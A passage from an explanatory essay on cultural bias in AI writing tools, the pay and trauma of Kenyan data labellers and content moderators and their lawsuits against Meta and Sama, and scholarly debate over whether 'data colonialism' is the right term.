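The study doesn't show how often chatbots write this way, but it justifies a larger one, with hundreds of stories for each name, equal numbers of men and women in each group, and readers who aren't told the names. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a fair result. Townships are still mostly Black because of apartheid, so some link between the names and the setting is realistic, but stories that put every Black character in a township would misrepresent the millions of Black South Africans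 who live elsewhere.

### Indian and American writers

The best evidence about style comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues with 60 Indians and 58 Americans recruited through a website for paid online tasks. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned people to write alone (24 Indians and 29 Americans) or with suggestions from GPT-4o (36 Indians and 29 Americans). The suggestions appeared in grey after the cursor, and the writer could accept them with one key.

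The model's first suggestions reflected American or at least foreign assumptions. For Indian writers, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first public figure it suggested was never the one the writer chose. The model adapted once the writer typed something that pointed to India.

| | Indians | Americans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
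| Average time with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Share of the final text that came from the model | 53% | 42% |
| Share of tasks in which the writer changed a suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

Indians and Americans saved about the same amount of time, and the small difference in the Indians' favour could be chance (p = 0.34). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more, but Americans gained more only per accepted suggestion, because Indians accepted more suggestions to get a similar benefit. The total time saved matters more to a writer who wants to finish an email.

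The paper also reports that Indians had to correct suggestions significantly more often. To test this, the researchers resampled their data 100 times and treated each resample as a new observation, which makes almost any difference look significant. With only 260 actual tasks, a gap of four percentage points could easily arise by chance.

The evidence that writing changed is stronger. The researchers trained a simple program to guess whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right 90.6 per cent of the time for texts written without suggestions and 83.5 per cent for texts written with them. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, little better than the 55 per cent it would have got by always guessing "Indian". The emails contained no festivals or food, so the change was not just Indian words disappearing. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain it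 either, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

Agarwal and colleagues compared people who had suggestions with people from the other country who had none, to see whose writing had shifted. Suggestions made Indians' writing more like that of unaided Americans and Americans' writing more like that of unaided Indians, but the Indian shift was about twice as large (effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.12, both small). Texts within each country also became more alike, by a similar amount in both. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o moved everyone's writing toward its own style, and that Indians shifted more because their style was further from the model's and they took more of their text from it.

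Texts written with suggestions also lost some content. One Indian who wrote alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one who had suggestions wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Without suggestions, one wrote of biryani "in Malabar style", with raita and date chutney. With them, the dish had "rich flavors and spices". There was less evidence that the suggestions changed people's preferences. Sushi appeared in three Indian texts with suggestions and none without, and the share choosing an Indian public figure fell from 13 of 24 without suggestions to 16 of 36 with them. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

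The participants earned a flat fee, so they had a reason to accept any suggestion that would finish the task, and someone writing to a real boss might be more careful. GPT-4o is also an old model now. But the Indian participants were mostly graduates who worked online in English, and people less confident in their English might rely on suggestions even more. Agarwal and colleagues propose that writing tools ask users for samples of their own prose. That should help, because the model adapted as soon as it had an Indian context.

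### Bias relative to what?

Calling GPT-4o's style biased implies that some other style would be neutral, and it is hard to say which. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, think the problem lies in the word "bias". Bias means deviation from a standard. A program that approves loans can be judged against an outside standard, such as a law against discrimination, but there is none for a chatbot that describes Diwali or gives advice about ageing parents. They cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson, which found that 82 per cent of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of it.

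Murray-Rust and colleagues suggest speaking of a model's "positionality" instead. The term comes from feminist philosophy, where it means the social position from which a person knows things. Researchers often state their own positionality in their publications so that readers can take it into account. Applied to a model, the term means that its output reflects a particular set of choices, which people can identify, own and dispute. It does not imply that the model has a life or experiences. This view rules out both a company's claim that its model is neutral and the idea that a model can speak for everyone because it learned from everyone.

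A model's position builds up in layers: the training text, later tuning, the deployer's instructions, the surrounding application and the conversation itself. The writing experiment shows why it helps to separate them. GPT-4o's training probably made pizza and Christmas the most likely suggestions. But the researchers' instructions also left out where the writer lived, and the suggestions changed when the conversation supplied that information. A developer could fix the instructions without retraining the model. Murray-Rust and colleagues also distinguish the position of a model's makers, the position they intend for the model and the position its output shows, since a company may sincerely intend a balance that it doesn't achieve.

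"Positionality" suits values and style better than it suits stereotypes. If a model recommends fewer Dalits for a job, Indians can judge it by their laws against caste discrimination, and "bias" is the right word. "Positionality" would make the fault sound like a point of view. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept the word "bias" for decisions of this kind. Still, a company could respond to their proposal by publishing a statement admitting that its model has a Western outlook, without changing the model.

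Such a statement would also need evidence. Developers can describe their own backgrounds and intentions, but someone has to question the model to find out what position its answers reflect, and Nguyen's results suggest that those answers may depend on the tone of the questions.

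## Who does the data work, and who gains from it?

AI companies typically pay contractors to hire people for data work. Some of these workers outline objects in photographs, transcribe speech, or record sentences. Others compare a chatbot's answers, and developers tune the model toward the answers the workers prefer. Workers also label violent and sexual text so that developers can train a filter to catch it. Content moderators, who decide which posts a platform should remove, often work for the same contractors.

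The best-documented contractor is Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi. Its clients have included OpenAI and Meta. A 404 Media reporter found that nearly everyone he spoke to in Kenya had done data work or knew someone who had, though he was there for a conference on AI and journalism.

The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss non-profit Personaldata.io have mapped where the work goes. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one of their maps shows data and knowledge flowing from 39 African countries to outsourcing firms, most of them in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and then to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. Only four of the outsourcing firms are in Africa.

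WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* explains that Kenya attracts contractors because many people there speak English and have internet access. The shortage of steady jobs attracts them too. CBS News puts youth unemployment as high as 67 per cent, and although counts that include only people with no work at all are far lower, contractors can easily find applicants either way. Part of Kenya's attraction dates from British rule, which made English the language of schools and offices. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) add in *Decolonial AI* that colonial history still affects how countries regulate labour, and they discuss data workers' low pay and poor protection under the heading "algorithmic exploitation".

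### What an hour of work pays

OpenAI needed labelled examples of hate speech, violence and sexual abuse to train a safety filter for ChatGPT. In 2023, TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* reported what Kenyan employees of its contractor, Sama, earned for labelling them. Business Today gives the price OpenAI agreed to pay Sama under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. The table compares these figures with the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, which TIME also reported.

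| OpenAI's labelling contracts, 2021 | Dollars an hour |
| --- | --- |
| Price OpenAI agreed to pay Sama | 12.50 |
| Highest take-home pay for a labeller | 2.00 |
| Minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist | 1.52 |
| Lowest take-home pay for a labeller | 1.32 |

The workers took home between 11 and 16 per cent of the price. The rest had to cover Sama's taxes, offices and supervisors as well as any profit. The comparison with a receptionist's minimum wage is rough, because the labellers' figures are after tax and the receptionist's is before it. But the lowest-paid labellers, who read about sexual abuse all day, seem to have earned about the legal minimum for a receptionist.

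Paying them more would have cost OpenAI very little. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. Adding $1.32 an hour, enough to double the lowest take-home pay, would have cost about $21,000, or roughly a tenth of the contracts' value.

Facebook's moderators in Nairobi earned slightly more. They said in court papers that they were paid about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 for moderators in other countries (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). The Kenyan figure is credible, since an Associated Press report gives their pay as 60,000 shillings ($414) a month, which is $2.12 an hour for a 45-hour week (Musambi, 2024, *Kenya*). The foreign figure is the moderators' own claim. Living costs are lower in Nairobi than in Europe or the United States, but the difference is smaller than the eight- or ninefold pay gap the moderators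 describe.

An hourly rate also leaves out unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* describes workers "on the bench", who receive no pay between projects but must remain on call, so they cannot easily take another job. This also happens in richer countries. Outlier, a website where people rate chatbots' answers, mostly does not pay for training and meetings. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, one worker in Portugal estimated that their actual pay was around $4 an hour, and one in the United States put it at less than $5. These are individual estimates, but they suggest that contractors can pay badly even where a colonial past is not the cause. It may be enough that workers compete individually for tasks and have no union.

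### What the work does to people

Odongo (2026) reports in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* that moderators at Sama originally had 70 seconds to review each item, and that managers later cut this to 50. At that pace, a moderator reviews about 500 items in seven hours. One moderator told a court that on his first day he watched footage of Boko Haram fighters in Nigeria making five bound men dig their own graves and then killing them with machetes.

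Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with serious conditions, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety and depression. Of those he evaluated, 81 per cent had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and their symptoms had lasted at least a year after they left the job. He concluded that the work was the main cause.

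These people were suing for compensation, so they may have been worse affected than their colleagues, and some may have had earlier traumas. But four of them developed an intense aversion to patterns of small holes after seeing decomposing bodies on Facebook, which is hard to attribute to anything else. Sama cut somewhat more than 200 jobs when it closed the moderation centre in 2023, so 140 serious cases would be a high rate even if several hundred people had worked there in total.

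Meta, Sama and Majorel, the contractor that took over the moderation, told the court that professionals had looked after the moderators' mental health. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for its labellers' pay and counselling, and that the labellers could decline disturbing tasks without penalty. The moderators say their medical insurance covered about 50,000 shillings, or $390. Many had signed confidentiality agreements, and Odongo reports that these kept some from telling a therapist what was causing their symptoms.

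### The case for the jobs

Defenders of the industry argue that these jobs are better than the workers' alternatives. Sama says it pays a living wage with full benefits. Its late founder, Leila Janah, argued that paying much more than local rates would "distort local labor markets", as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* records. She had a point, since a company that paid labellers several times a nurse's salary might draw nurses out of hospitals. Mohamed and colleagues also acknowledge that data work can bring economic development and flexible hours.

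Many moderators valued the work. According to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, they told the court that it protected children and spared families from finding pictures of dead relatives online. They also said they came from poor backgrounds and needed the money. The man who watched the five killings stayed because he did not want to lose the job. His decision shows that he expected his alternatives to be worse, but it doesn't show that his employer treated him fairly.

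The defence is strongest when workers know what they are accepting. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moved to Nairobi in 2019 to work for Sama, says he had no idea the job could damage his health. His lawyers say Sama advertised moderation jobs under titles such as "call centre agents". If that is true, his acceptance of the job is poor evidence that he preferred it to the alternatives.

Workers also had little power to improve their terms once they had started. Motaung tried to form a union, and Sama dismissed him soon afterwards. The company says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Other workers had come from abroad and lost their work permits along with their jobs. For *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, Hellerstein (2023) interviewed a moderator she calls Wabe, who had taught science at a university in his home country. People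 in his position may accept terms that someone with his education would normally refuse.

Janah's argument about labour markets supports keeping wages near local rates, but it doesn't justify vague job advertisements or inadequate psychological care. A client could pay for better care without raising wages enough to draw nurses out of hospitals.

A more serious objection to demanding better terms is that the client may leave. In April 2026 Meta ended its remaining contract with Sama, and about 1,100 people faced dismissal, according to Africanews' *1,100 Kenyan workers face lay off as Meta ends contract with Sama* (2026). Meta said that Sama had not met its standards. Earlier that year, two Swedish newspapers and the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa had reported that Sama's workers were labelling disturbing footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. HapaKenya (2026) mentions speculation that Meta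 left because of the resulting scandal. Whatever the reason, the workers lost their income, so some would understandably rather keep a bad job than risk a public fight over it.

### Meta in the Kenyan courts

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting. In March 2023 more than 180 other moderators brought a second case over their dismissal. They said Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama.

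Meta's defence is that it isn't registered in Kenya and never employed the moderators. Nothias (2026) recounts in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* how the courts have responded. In February 2023 a labour court judge refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case, after his lawyers pointed out that the company offers its services in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there. In the second case another judge held that Meta was the moderators' true employer, partly because they used Facebook's own software to do the work. Mediation failed later that year, and in December the court refused the moderators' request to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases.

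In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to answer questions about her sworn statement. According to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026), the moderators dispute her claim that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them. The court had combined the two cases but had not set a date for the main hearing. The moderators have won the right to sue Meta in Kenya, but the court has not decided whether the companies trafficked, underpaid or injured anyone. In allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), one moderator, Naftali Wambalo, said after another postponement that the delay amounted to a denial of justice.

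Thirty people who worked for Sama until recently have brought a new case, mainly about the smart-glasses footage and the confidentiality agreements. They want 100 million shillings (about $775,000) each. One says his first assignments contained only sexual material, which his job description had not mentioned. Kenya's data protection regulator has opened its own investigation into the glasses. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, renewed its call for compensation and stricter regulation of outsourcing.

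Another case concerns people whom moderators failed to protect, as in Myanmar. In November 2021, gunmen in Ethiopia killed Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, three weeks after a Facebook post accused him of links to Tigrayan rebels. His son and two other petitioners want Meta to hire enough moderators who know the local languages and to set up a $1.6 billion fund for victims. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the Kenyan court accepted the case because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. A company that keeps such work out of a country may therefore be harder to sue there. The court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026.

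Gathimba argues that the Kenyan government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. In November 2024, TechCabal reported on a proposed law that would make outsourcing firms liable for employees' claims. If the law did not also cover the firms' clients, workers would be protected only against the weaker of the two companies. The courts have been more helpful to workers. Omelo and Nyarianya, in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, report a ruling that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from the collective agreements at the places where they work.

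### Testing where the law is weaker

Mohamed and colleagues describe "ethics dumping" as another way companies use people in poorer countries. The term means moving harmful or unethical research to places where the people affected have less protection. A company might, for example, test a system abroad because data protection law at home would forbid it.

Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy notorious for using Facebook data without users' consent. They write that it tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain, and that it intended to use them later in the United States and Britain. They add that the tools "actively interfered in electoral processes and worked against social cohesion", and cite a 2018 book by the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola.

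The dates fit this account poorly. Kenya voted in August 2017, after the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election of 2016, so the 2017 Kenyan campaign cannot have been a rehearsal for the campaigns that made the company famous. The company had also worked for American candidates in 2014, before the Nigerian election. It may still have learned things in Africa that it meant to use elsewhere.

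There is also little evidence that the tools changed how people voted. In Nigeria, supporters of President Goodluck Jonathan hired the company, but he lost. In Kenya its client, President Uhuru Kenyatta, won, but he was already in office and might have won anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not receive the company's material, and Mohamed and colleagues cite no such comparison. Cambridge Analytica's executives had good reason to exaggerate their influence to customers, so their boasts are weak evidence.

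The complaint about ethics dumping does not depend on whether the campaigns worked. Kenya had no general data protection law until 2019, so voters had few ways to find out what data the company held about them or to stop it. Mohamed and colleagues also ask why the company's conduct drew international attention only after it affected Western elections.

Companies can do something similar without going abroad. Another of their examples is Palantir, an American data company that tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval. The program disproportionately affected African Americans. Palantir gained no advantage from foreign law there, but the people it tested the program on could do little about it.

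### Revenue, ownership and computers

Data workers earn little partly because a contractor can easily replace them. Their pay therefore depends on what other Kenyans would accept, regardless of the product's revenue. OpenAI takes in billions of dollars a year, and its contracts with Sama were worth $200,000. Nobody can say how much of OpenAI's revenue came from the labels, since the filter they helped build is only one part of ChatGPT. But OpenAI could hardly have offered ChatGPT to the public without some way to block abusive text.

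Most of the profits go to owners outside Kenya, since Sama, Meta and OpenAI are all American companies. Kenya gets the wages and some tax, although Sama's local company is registered in an export processing zone, which normally exempts a business from corporate tax for its first ten years. Kenyans can also use the products, often for free.

Computing capacity is even more concentrated. In 2025, researchers at Oxford University found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of those available to other organisations. Mohamed and colleagues quote a 2017 prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that most developing countries would become economic dependents of whichever of those two countries supplied their AI software. A Kenyan company that wants to train a large model can hire experienced labellers in Nairobi,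 but it will probably have to rent computers from a foreign supplier.

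## Is "colonial" the right word for the data and AI industry?

Foreign companies own the big car factories in Slovakia and pay workers there less than they would at home, yet hardly anyone calls this colonial. Writers who use the word for data and AI therefore have to show more than foreign ownership and low wages. They disagree about what else they must show, so an objection that defeats one version of the argument may not apply to another.

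### A land grab for data

Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, insist that they do not mean "colonialism" as a metaphor. Colonies supplied the resources and profits on which industrial capitalism grew. In their view, companies are now seizing a resource of similar importance, human life turned into data. People supply it through "data relations", arrangements that record everyone who takes part, such as using a social network or driving for Uber. They expect data relations to become as normal as working for a wage, and to prepare the way for a new stage of capitalism that they cannot yet describe.

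Couldry and Mejias's best-known illustration compares the terms of service that people accept with one click to the Requerimiento, a text that Spanish conquerors read out to indigenous people in the Americas. It told listeners, in a language they did not understand, to accept Spanish rule and the Catholic Church or face dispossession and slavery. In both cases, a formality creates the appearance of consent.

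The historian Quinn Slobodian, whose essay *Digital Bandung* appeared in The Ideas Letter, finds the comparison with colonialism strained. People under colonial rule could hardly miss it, but most users need someone to tell them what companies do with their data. A user can also refuse the terms and lose only the service, though that may be a serious loss if an employer requires the app.

Couldry and Mejias see another parallel in how law followed conquest. They draw on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, even though he approved of colonialism. Schmitt thought that European conquerors had acted outside existing law and then built a new legal order on what they held. He justified this by Europe's supposedly superior rationality. Couldry and Mejias argue that data companies also took the data first, and that legal debate now concerns what they may do with it. The companies justify this by promising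 better knowledge.

New industries often get ahead of the law, as radio and aviation did, so data collection isn't colonial just because it did too. But Couldry and Mejias's argument differs from ordinary complaints about privacy, because they object to continuous collection itself, whether or not people consent. They also oppose paying people for their data, since payment would make the collection seem legitimate.

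### American technology and the older empire

Kwet (2019), in *Digital colonialism*, argues that American multinationals exercise imperial control over the Global South by owning software, hardware and network connections, which lets them charge rent and watch what people do. In his view, this control extends an existing economic imperialism.

In a later essay, also called *Digital colonialism*, Kwet describes how this works in South African schools. Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments and trained teachers to use its products. It had also tried to stop African governments from adopting Linux, a free alternative to Windows. A pupil whose only computer comes from school learns on software somebody else chose, and may later prefer it as a programmer. Microsoft proposed to the national education department that it collect data "for the lifecycle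 of the user", which for some pupils would have continued into adulthood.

For the wider pattern, Kwet relies on the economist Sean Starrs, who divided the profits of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies by country. American companies took 76 per cent of the profits in software and IT services, and Chinese companies took 10 per cent. In hardware, American companies took 63 per cent and Chinese companies took 6 per cent. These figures are about five years old.

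Kwet's account is specific enough to check, but its weakness is that schools in Germany and Denmark also depend on Microsoft and Google. Couldry and Mejias worry that it could be redescribed as ordinary surveillance capitalism in countries that empire had already weakened. Kwet could reply that Denmark can afford to switch suppliers, while a poor South African province cannot. That seems right, but it makes poverty the immediate cause of the dependence, and colonial history then matters only as far as it explains the poverty.

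### Oppression, exploitation and dispossession

Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac, then at the AI company DeepMind, and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford University applied decolonial theory to their own field, AI. They sort its harms into three kinds.

- Algorithmic oppression means that automated decisions extend one group's subordination to another. A program for choosing American patients for extra care used their past health spending as a measure of need, and turned away Black patients more often than white ones.
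- Algorithmic exploitation means that an industry takes unfair advantage of people, often ones who are already marginalised. It includes badly paid data work and the testing of risky systems where the law is weak.
- Algorithmic dispossession means that rules and policies concentrate power or assets in a few hands. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a 2019 declaration on international data flows because they did not see their priorities in it.

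An engineer could improve the health program by having it predict illness instead of spending, without knowing anything about slavery or segregation. But somebody who knew that history might have suspected in advance that American hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. Mohamed and colleagues call this use of history "foresight", and it is the most persuasive part of their case. It can help identify which groups to check before anything goes wrong.

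The 2020 paper "Decolonial AI" proposes three tactics for AI researchers. The first is "critical technical practice", a term from the computer scientist Philip Agre. Engineers who follow it question their assumptions while they build, for instance by asking whom a measure of fairness protects. The second is "reverse tutelage", in which people with power learn from people without it. In one case the paper cites, users exposed the limitations of a program for rating toxic comments, and its developers documented improvements in later versions. The third is to build political communities that can contest how companies and governments use AI. Examples include Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning organisation.

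The second tactic is the easiest to put into practice, because it includes writing down what a dataset contains and leaves out. Mohamed and colleagues admit that such methods may not have come from critical theory. The third tactic is rather vague. They want a shift from benevolence to solidarity, but a company can sponsor a conference in Africa without giving anyone there a say in its products. They do not test whether any of the tactics reduces harm.

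### Does every unequal relation count?

The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who studies online labour, sympathises with much of this criticism but doubts that "colonial" is the right word. In *Digital Labor Studies Go Global* (2017), he warns against treating every international imbalance of power as neocolonial, because doing so trivialises what happened under colonial rule. He also thought the term fitted the facts badly. France and Spain had large empires but were not major buyers of cheap labour on online platforms. American buyers had extended their reach to Pakistan and Ukraine, which had been outside their country's traditional sphere of influence, but had invested relatively little in Latin America, which had been within it.

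Casilli further objects that talk of colonialism can present people in the Global South as passive victims outside history. People there also use the internet for fun and creative work, and their countries have growing media industries. He prefers Quijano's term "coloniality", which does not imply colonial government.

Nothias showed that digital rights activists in the Global South helped develop the vocabulary of digital colonialism. A word they chose for their own campaigns can hardly deny them agency, though foreign academics might still use it in a way that does. In *Colonialismo digital*, García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo reviewed 51 academic texts on "digital colonialism" and found that 36 had a lead author based in the Global North. They add that the South's share was still higher than usual in academic publishing.

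Segura and Waisbord, two other critics of the term, argued in 2019 that "data extractivism" would describe data companies better because these companies do not use brutal physical force. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonisers also came to rely on law and supposedly scientific record-keeping. They argue that colonialism always varied in its methods, and that its core is a few people's claim to the world's resources in the name of universal rationality.

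This answer is incomplete. Colonial law and record-keeping were backed by soldiers, unlike an app's terms of service. If the definition doesn't require violence, settlement or foreign rule, it also seems to fit the English landlords who enclosed common land in their own country and called it improvement. Couldry and Mejias may be right that enclosure and empire share a logic, but if "colonial" covers both, readers can't tell which one a writer means.

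### China and the missing outsider

Calzati's *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* (2020) argues that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as if it had a fixed essence and neglect the material history behind data collection. He uses China to rethink some of their main claims.

Couldry and Mejias answer that a general theory need not assume that data collection works the same way everywhere. They also say data colonialism has two poles, China and the West, but that doesn't explain what is colonial about a company in Shenzhen collecting data from people in Shenzhen. They would say that the taking of data matters wherever it happens, and *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (Couldry and Mejias, 2025) applies the thesis to developments in the American government. This is consistent, but it removes the outside power that distinguishes colonialism from exploitation at home. García Domínguez and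 Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo suggest calling accounts of this kind "digital coloniality", which seems a better fit.

Kwet's version keeps the idea of an outside power but doesn't easily account for powers other than the United States. He acknowledged that Chinese companies had large foreign markets in 5G networks, surveillance cameras and social media, but treated these as exceptions. CCCB Lab's *Countering Digital Colonialism* instead discusses China's Digital Silk Road, its programme of digital projects abroad, alongside American corporate power. If an African city can become as dependent on Chinese cameras as on Microsoft's cloud, the history of American empire explains only some cases of dependence.

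### Is the theory decolonial at all?

Decolonial scholars object that their ideas recur in the theory of data colonialism but are not its main focus. For Quijano, coloniality rests on Europe's belief that its way of knowing was objective and valid for everyone, whereas Couldry and Mejias start from the extraction of data as a resource. A reader could accept their account and conclude that stricter privacy law, or a government keeping its citizens' data in the country, would solve the problem. Neither remedy would challenge the assumption that Western categories are neutral.

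Couldry and Mejias do discuss knowledge. They call it "cognitive injustice" to assume that collecting ever more data is the only path to understanding people, and they quote Quijano on the value of other views. But this discussion comes near the end of the essay, after they have set out the theory of extraction, so the critics seem right about the emphasis. The dispute, however, is over whether the theory belongs to the decolonial school of thought, and a theory of extraction could be correct without belonging to it.

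### Are data found or made?

The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun admires Couldry and Mejias's book *Data Grab* (2024) but questions its central image of a land grab. She points out in *'Data Colonialism' and the Political Economy of Big Tech* (2025) that this image suggests data exist in a raw form, as oil does, when in fact somebody decides what to record and which categories to use. She compares the damage to rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers. The Indian loan records that credit men with women's repayments illustrate her point, because the lenders created a false history rather than extracting a true one.

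Couldry and Mejias had rejected the comparison with oil in 2019, when they called data a social construct. In the same essay they mocked Google for announcing, a day after a privacy fine, that data were "more like sunlight than oil". In their view, companies appropriate human life, which has to be reorganised before it yields any data. Arun recognises that they know this but thinks the image still misleads.

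Land is also a poor comparison because a family that loses its field can no longer farm it, whereas a person whose messages a company copies still has them. Couldry and Mejias would locate the loss in what they call the "space of the self", the minimum of integrity that people need to be selves at all. Constant monitoring can do that kind of damage, as it did in East Germany, where the secret police spied on citizens, but "surveillance" describes the harm more exactly than "dispossession".

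Arun suggests "corporate imperialism" as a framework because companies shape the law as well as breaking or avoiding it. They lobby trade bodies and legislatures around the world for rules that suit their business. In California, for example, Proposition 22 lets Uber and Lyft treat their drivers as independent contractors. Her term fits companies that influence governments without replacing them. However, she thinks colonial inequalities still determine who does which job in the data economy.

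### Middlemen, pleasures and pensions

Slobodian's main complaint is that critics of digital empire have a crude idea of empire. They imagine total control from the centre, whereas most empires ruled cheaply through local authorities and bought goods through local merchants, known as compradors. Trade was unequal but went in both directions. Silver from Potosí, in present-day Bolivia, mattered mainly because China wanted it.

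This objection improves the colonial comparison more than it damages it. Kwet's South African material includes possible compradors, or local middlemen, such as CloudEd, a local company that was helping Google seek its first contract with a provincial education department. A critic who looks for such middlemen will ask who inside the country gains from a foreign system, which a simple story of plunder leaves out. Looking for them would also help explain why a government might side with a foreign company against its own workers.

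Slobodian also thinks the literature undervalues pleasure. People watch videos for hours because they enjoy them, and online shopping saves them a trip. The convenience is partly real, although Couldry and Mejias speak of a "myth of convenience". A colonial reading can allow for this, since sugar and tea were pleasures too. But consumers in Europe enjoyed most of those pleasures, whereas a Facebook user both supplies the data and enjoys the product.

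Users may even receive some of the profits. More than half of Americans own technology shares, directly or through pensions and other funds. Slobodian therefore suggests the term "digital creoles" for people who are exploited but also benefit. His argument concerns the Global North, and a content moderator in Nairobi is unlikely to have a pension fund that owns Meta shares. The objection is therefore strong against Couldry and Mejias, who apply the same thesis to users in Ohio and Nairobi, but weak against Kwet, who doesn't.

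Slobodian concludes that "empire" can mobilise people even though it explains little. The Indian campaign against Free Basics supports the claim about mobilising people. The label could also do harm if it suggests a bad remedy. People who think of a technology company as an empire may seek national independence, and a government that wins control over data can use that data to watch its own citizens. Slobodian gives this risk as one reason critics rarely call for digital nationalism, with China's internet controls as the leading example.

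### Land and African agency

Some of the sharpest objections are to the word "decolonise". In *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012), Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued that decolonisation means returning land to indigenous peoples, and that settlers who apply the word to better teaching or fairer research can feel relieved of guilt while keeping the land. The argument applies most directly to settler countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, because independence did not return the land there to its earlier owners.

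Mohamed and colleagues distinguish territorial decolonisation, which ends colonial rule, from structural decolonisation, which tries to undo its effects on language, economics and thought. They say their paper is about the second. Tuck and Yang would probably object that this substitutes other goals for the return of land. The distinction at least makes clear that a company claiming to have "decolonised" a dataset may have added better data but has not returned any land.

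In *Against Decolonisation* (2022), the Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the word "decolonisation" for the end of colonial rule but objects to its wider use. He rejects the demand that formerly colonised people also give up every idea or institution with a colonial past. He argues that Africans have adopted and changed many of these for their own purposes, and that calling them all colonial leftovers ignores those choices. By this reasoning, a Nigerian programmer who works in English has made use of the language and is not necessarily a victim of it.

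This criticism applies to some writers on AI more than to others. Ali's claim that computing is colonial "through and through" is clearly open to it. It is harder to apply to Mohamed and colleagues, because they describe several kinds of decolonisation. One, which rejects imitation of the West, is close to what Táíwò opposes. Another keeps existing knowledge and makes room for alternatives, and Táíwò would have little reason to object to it.

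Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, shares the worry that the word is losing its force, and blames reformers who use it for modest changes. His remedy is to abolish the political, ecological and epistemic borders that AI creates or reinforces, an idea he takes from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe. This demand restores the radical tone but makes the term even broader, and it would be hard to say when a developer had met it.

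### What would a colonial pattern look like?

Most of these disputes are about definitions, but evidence could help if a colonial explanation predicted something that market concentration does not. A colonial explanation predicts that companies would look for workers in their own country's former colonies, whereas if only company size and wages mattered, the biggest buyers would look for cheap labour anywhere.

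Casilli has since collected relevant evidence on who does data work for whom. The Expert Committee on Democracy at Work's *Hearing Report* (2025) records his testimony on the subject to a Spanish government committee. The table's first two columns show the main flows he described, and the other two compare them with colonial history and language.

| Where people do the work | Whose companies buy it | Did the buyers' country rule there? | Shared language |
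| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya, Nigeria | Mainly the United States | No | English |
| Tunisia, Côte d'Ivoire, Madagascar | France | Yes | French |
| Argentina, Colombia, Venezuela, Brazil | The United States and Europe, especially Spain | Spain did, except in Brazil | Spanish with Spain, except in Brazil |
| India, the Philippines | The United States | Only in the Philippines | English |
| Poorer Chinese cities | Companies in Shenzhen, Shanghai and other coastal centres | No | Chinese |
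| Some African countries | China | No | Usually none |

The French and Spanish rows match what a colonial explanation predicts, but they go against Casilli's earlier finding that France and Spain bought little. He may have missed this pattern in 2017 because he relied on data from online platforms, while French companies also use outsourcing firms in Madagascar. In *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues stress how much can be learned from non-English-speaking countries, which researchers have studied less.

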